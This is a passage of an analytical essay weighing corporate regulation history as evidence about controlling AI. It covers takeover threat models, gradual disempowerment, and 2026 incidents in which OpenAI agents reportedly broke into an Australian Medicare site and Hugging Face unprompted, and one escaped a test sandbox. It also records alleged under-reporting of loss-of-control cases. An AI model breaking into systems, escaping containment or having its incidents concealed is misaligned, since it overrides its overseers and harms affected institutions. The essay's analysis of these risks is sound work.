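Even a random sample of industries would show only how societies handle companies. Whether it shows anything about AI depends on how closely an AI system resembles a company. On the sceptical reading, the resemblance is too weak for the record to be much evidence either way.

### Why companies may be poor models of superintelligence

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky's article on the online reference site Arbital, makes the most detailed case for this. Companies beat individuals at work that many people can do side by side, so Boeing designs better airliners than any one of its engineers could. They have no such advantage when the work has to happen in one person's head. A company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have picked its strongest player, but it would still have lost to the world champion.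 Similarly, in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of opponents who voted on their moves online.

Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing airliners. A simple model shows why extra staff help so little. Suppose the quality of people's strategic ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and a company always adopts the best idea anyone suggests:

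| People asked | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |

Real companies do worse than this, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers don't always recognize the best idea. A superintelligence might routinely have ideas worth 200, which no realistic number of employees would match.

Robert Miles makes a similar point about speed. A company can get more work done by hiring, but it can't react faster than the people who have to approve the reaction. He thinks this slowness is a big part of why companies stay controllable, since even governments sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. That is plausible, but the histories support it only in part. Cigarette makers published their "Frank Statement" within weeks of meeting at the Plaza Hotel, and Congress took another twelve years to require even a mild warning label. Governments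 often caught up with companies through persistence rather than speed, and persistence works only if the opponent does not become much stronger in the meantime.

Companies also consist of people, who limit what the company will do. Arbital observes that even at tobacco companies, nobody wants to be turned into paperclips. (The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI system that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.) The employees' wish to survive protects the public against a sudden catastrophe that would kill the directors too. It protects much less against slow harms. Executives sold leaded gasoline, for example, even though they also breathed the air in American cities.

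Each company also faces governments, rivals, trading partners and public opinion, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. Much of this pressure falls on individuals. If a chief executive had a rival murdered, the company might gain, but the executive would risk prison.

A paperclip maximizer might escape all these limits. It could improve its own basic methods of thinking, whereas a company can't redesign its employees' brains. It could run many copies of itself that cooperated perfectly. A small lead over other AI projects might also become a large one. If the leading system thought 100 times as fast as a person, a two-month lead over its nearest rival would give it time for nearly 17 years of human thinking.

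Katja Grace asked anyone who fears AI more than companies to name the feature that makes the difference, and this list is an answer. It also supports Yudkowsky's charge that it is a fallacy, which he calls "precedented therefore harmless", to argue that superintelligences are no more dangerous than companies because companies already exist. The same reasoning would imply that a nearby supernova would be manageable because people have always lived with fire. He is equally critical of people who say that companies are the real danger. They may be right about companies, but they have changed the subject unless they first show that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

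In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander warns that the comparison between companies and AI will carry people "off a cliff" if they take it too far. People call the Pentagon budget a black hole, but when astronomers were unsure whether black holes existed, nobody offered the budget as evidence. He also thinks the human brain finds resemblances so easily that finding one proves very little.

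These arguments are strong against anyone who treats corporate history as a forecast of how superintelligence will behave, but weaker in other respects. Nearly every difference on Yudkowsky's list would make AI harder to control, so the list could support the alarming argument, in which companies are the easy case. The list also describes a system far beyond anything that existed in 2026. Most of it doesn't apply to companies that build AI, which have lawyers and shareholders like other companies.

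### What made correction possible

The five histories suggest seven conditions that helped correction. How well these conditions hold for AI depends on whether society is trying to control a company that builds AI, an organization in which AI systems do most of the work, or an AI system acting on its own.

| Condition | Company that builds AI | Organization staffed largely by AI | AI system acting on its own |
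|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Usually months or years | Less, because fewer steps wait for a person | Perhaps hours or minutes |
| Human insiders | Many | Few | None |
| People to sue or jail | Executives and the company itself | Owners, who may know little | Only its developer or user |
| Outside powers of equal ability | Governments and rivals | Governments, if they keep up | Perhaps other AI systems |
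| Measurable harm | Partly, if outsiders get access | Partly | Actions often, aims hardly |
| Substitutes | Older or narrower systems | Human staff, at a higher cost | Another system, if people still have the choice |
| Reversibility | Good, except for published models | Worse as human skills fade | Good until it can resist or copy itself |

Companies that build AI meet most of the conditions. One is having insiders who speak out, and in June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of such companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking for protection when they raise concerns. The companies meet the measurement condition least well. Anyone with the right instruments could sample the air for CFCs, but only the developer can examine an unreleased model, much as the lead industry controlled most of the research on lead.

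Substitutes also help less than they appear to, because a company competing to have the best model can't make do with last year's, even if a customer can. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports Russell's claim that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Russell can't know what every chief executive wants, but his account fits Milton Friedman's point that owners can dismiss a manager who spends their money to satisfy his own conscience.

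An AI system acting on its own fails more of the tests. Nobody can jail it, and a threat to fine its developer influences it only if the developer can control it. In one respect, though, it should be easier to stop than a company, because an engineer can delete a program without a hearing. Johns-Manville could go to court, file for bankruptcy and resume business. The advantage lasts only while the engineer knows where all the copies are and that there is a reason to delete them.

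### Organizations that no longer need people

The middle column of the table is perhaps the most neglected. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They can refuse to cooperate, which gives them influence even where they have no vote. If AI systems come to do the work, pay for the state and staff its offices, that influence shrinks. This can happen without anyone planning it or any single AI system seizing power.

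The corporate cases give the argument some support, because the companies needed the workers whose illnesses revealed the harm and the insiders who leaked company secrets. A company staffed by AI would have neither. Its AI staff might report wrongdoing if trained to, but the company would choose the training.

Oil-rich governments are a partial test of the wider claim, since many of them need little from their citizens and some treat them badly. Norway's government does not treat its citizens badly, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still run it.

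One can also object that the last step of the argument assumes what it sets out to explain. If the AI systems in these organizations did what people wanted, they would notice that people were losing control and give it back. The loss of control would therefore still require misaligned AI, as in the older stories of a sudden takeover. This objection seems partly right, but AI staff could each serve their own employers faithfully while the employers competed to need fewer people, and no single employer could stop the competition. Profit would still conflict with the public good, and companies would have lost some of the people who now keep that conflict in check.

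### Chances to stop

A more hopeful argument holds that people will have many opportunities to intervene before AI becomes uncontrollable. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from newspaper articles and interviews:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, its dependence on people for energy and computer chips, the full automation of the economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and people's ability to switch it off.
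3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive for as long as it needed them to maintain its power supply. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried.

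Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are nearly worthless. By definition it would outperform people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money, gain access to systems nobody meant it to use, and prepare for an attempt to switch it off. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognize a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it, and they doubt that either would happen. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory joined.

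Their criticism of the later checkpoints is persuasive about a full superintelligence, but less so about the systems that will probably precede it, which may be dangerous without being able to outwit everybody. People may get many chances to stop those systems but not take them. The Surgeon General's 1925 conference on leaded gasoline was such a chance, and it did not lead to a ban.

The number of checkpoints is also less reassuring than it seems. If each of five had a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system, and they worked independently, the chance that all of them would fail would be

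0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

But if all five depended on the same thing, such as whether a company was willing to fall behind its rivals, they would tend to fail together, and the chance might be close to 50%. The checks on leaded gasoline failed together for forty years because most of them relied on research that the industry paid for.

### Two incidents in 2026

Until 2026, writers had to argue about society's response to uncontrolled AI mostly by analogy. Two break-ins that year provide some direct evidence. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, committed both without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. One agent got into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Others broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

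In the Australian case, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent was researching medical spending when it entered the site on June 19. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering billions of runs, but did not tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. The breach was public by September 24 (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

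Hugging Face found its intruders much sooner. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* dates the agents' activity to July 9–13 and Hugging Face's disclosure to July 16. OpenAI said publicly on July 21 that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
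|---|---|---|
| Break-in | July 9–13 | June 19 |
| Detection | By July 16, by Hugging Face | By August 12, by OpenAI |
| Public disclosure | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | By September 24 |
| OpenAI's action | Announced tighter security by August 26 | Notified the agency on September 10 |
| Main government response | California sued on November 16 | Plan for a regulator on November 10 |
| Binding rule made in response | None yet | None yet; legislation planned for 2027 |

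The public learned of one break-in within days and of the other after about 14 weeks, largely because of who discovered each one. Hugging Face was a victim and had a strong reason to report it. In the Medicare case only OpenAI knew, and it waited at least 29 days to tell anyone. According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, during that time, and the break-in didn't come up. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that the company should have informed those affected much earlier. Antena 3 also reports that staff used AI to draft part of the email to the agency, though people checked and sent it.

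The delay matters more if AI speeds up attacks. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, says the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, the 36 hours the agency left its email unread were already too long. But defenders can use AI too. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that in October the government took several websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a widely used programming language.

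All of this is far faster than the correction of any of the five industries, but the comparison is uneven because these lags start with an incident and the industrial ones start with a warning. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that people might be unable to interfere with a fast machine in time, and had better be sure that it had the purpose they really wanted. Counting from that general warning, correction has taken 66 years so far. A quick first reaction can also be followed by a long delay. New York and several states banned leaded gasoline soon after the Bayway deaths in 1924, but the first national rule took another fifty years.

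The incidents were also easy tests, because a society can be expected to quickly correct a minor, embarrassing accident that the company admits. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor. OpenAI did not deny what had happened, and no agent is known to have resisted being shut down.

Even so, stopping the agents proved harder than noticing them. OpenAI had called the July break-in a "warning shot" and strengthened its security. California alleges in its complaint that another agent escaped from its isolated test environment on September 20. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost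 control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK cautions that 80 incidents doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. If the figures are correct, the public knew of at most a third of the cases, so published accidents are another unrepresentative sample for judging AI.

### Promises, penalties and rules

OpenAI also slowed its own work. In August, Axios reported that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September the Associated Press reported a broader pause covering its latest models. OpenAI gave up some time in a race it badly wants to win, which is better than the record Swoboda and his colleagues describe and better than anything Ethyl did between its brief suspension of sales in 1925 and the federal limits of the 1970s. But OpenAI decided when to pause and what would justify resuming.

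Promises of this kind, such as Robert Kehoe's about lead and DuPont's about CFCs, have a poor history. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. One can defend this, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, but every company could use the same reasoning to justify not stopping.

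The White House accord that six technology companies signed on September 29 calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it does not solve this problem because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It is too early to say whether the accord will prevent binding laws, as cigarette makers hoped their voluntary agreements would.

AI companies have also asked for binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report. Reporting is much less of a burden than not building a model, so this does not show that they would accept stricter limits. Their request resembles DuPont's support for international limits on CFCs once it expected regulation anyway. Companies in that position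 can help a regulator, whatever their aims.

Australia's plan goes further than the accord. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, and Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reports that firms will have to notify the government of security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. These requirements would deal directly with the problem of measurement. The review also suggests a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Burke explained that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would make it possible to punish a person or company when an AI system acts without instructions, which may not be possible under existing law. Australian police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation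 into the Medicare case, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review recommends that officials consider reporting deadlines, but does not yet create a duty to report or set a start date. A reporting law would also have to overcome companies' incentive not to look for incidents, since those that look hardest will have the most to report. Australia plans to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which should help.

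In the United States the pressure has come mostly from states. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that by August 4, fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep everything related to the Hugging Face break-in. Such orders matter because internal documents did so much to decide the tobacco and asbestos cases. California's suit asks a court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure conditions, and seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be

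80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. The order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money, as it would be binding and would come from outside the company.

### How far the record should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows what it means for the corporate record to be relevant but weak. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that society could control advanced AI. The record to explain is that companies did great harm and that society corrected most of it, usually late. Suppose this record is 80% likely in a world where AI is controllable and 60% likely in a world where it isn't. Then the updated chance is

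(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%.

The numbers are invented, but there are reasons to make the two likelihoods fairly close. Societies that are good at controlling things would probably do better with both companies and AI, so the record should be somewhat more likely if AI is controllable. But correction of the five industries depended on conditions such as insiders and slow opponents, which could hold for companies whether or not AI is controllable. Someone who thinks a well-run society would have acted much faster could reverse the two likelihoods, and the same record would then lower the belief that AI is controllable to 43%. So people who agree on every date in the five histories can still disagree about whether they are evidence for or against AI being controllable.

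The starting belief matters more than the update. A person who starts at 10% rises only to about 13%. The five industries' cases overlap too much to count as separate pieces of evidence, so it would be a mistake to apply the update once for each, which would raise 50% to 81%. The cases involve many of the same governments, courts and scientific methods, and people chose them partly because the delays were long.

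The record of late corrections should be stronger evidence about whether society can control the companies that build AI than about whether it can control an AI system acting on its own. Suppose this record is 80% likely if those companies are controllable and only 30% likely if they are not, because the same legislatures and courts will be dealing with the same kind of opponent. A 50% belief that the companies are controllable then rises to about 73%. For an AI system acting on its own, direct evidence should soon be more useful than evidence from any number of old industries. If people shut down an AI system that tried to stop them, that would be better evidence about control than the removal of lead from gasoline, although success against a weak system might still be little evidence about a much stronger one.
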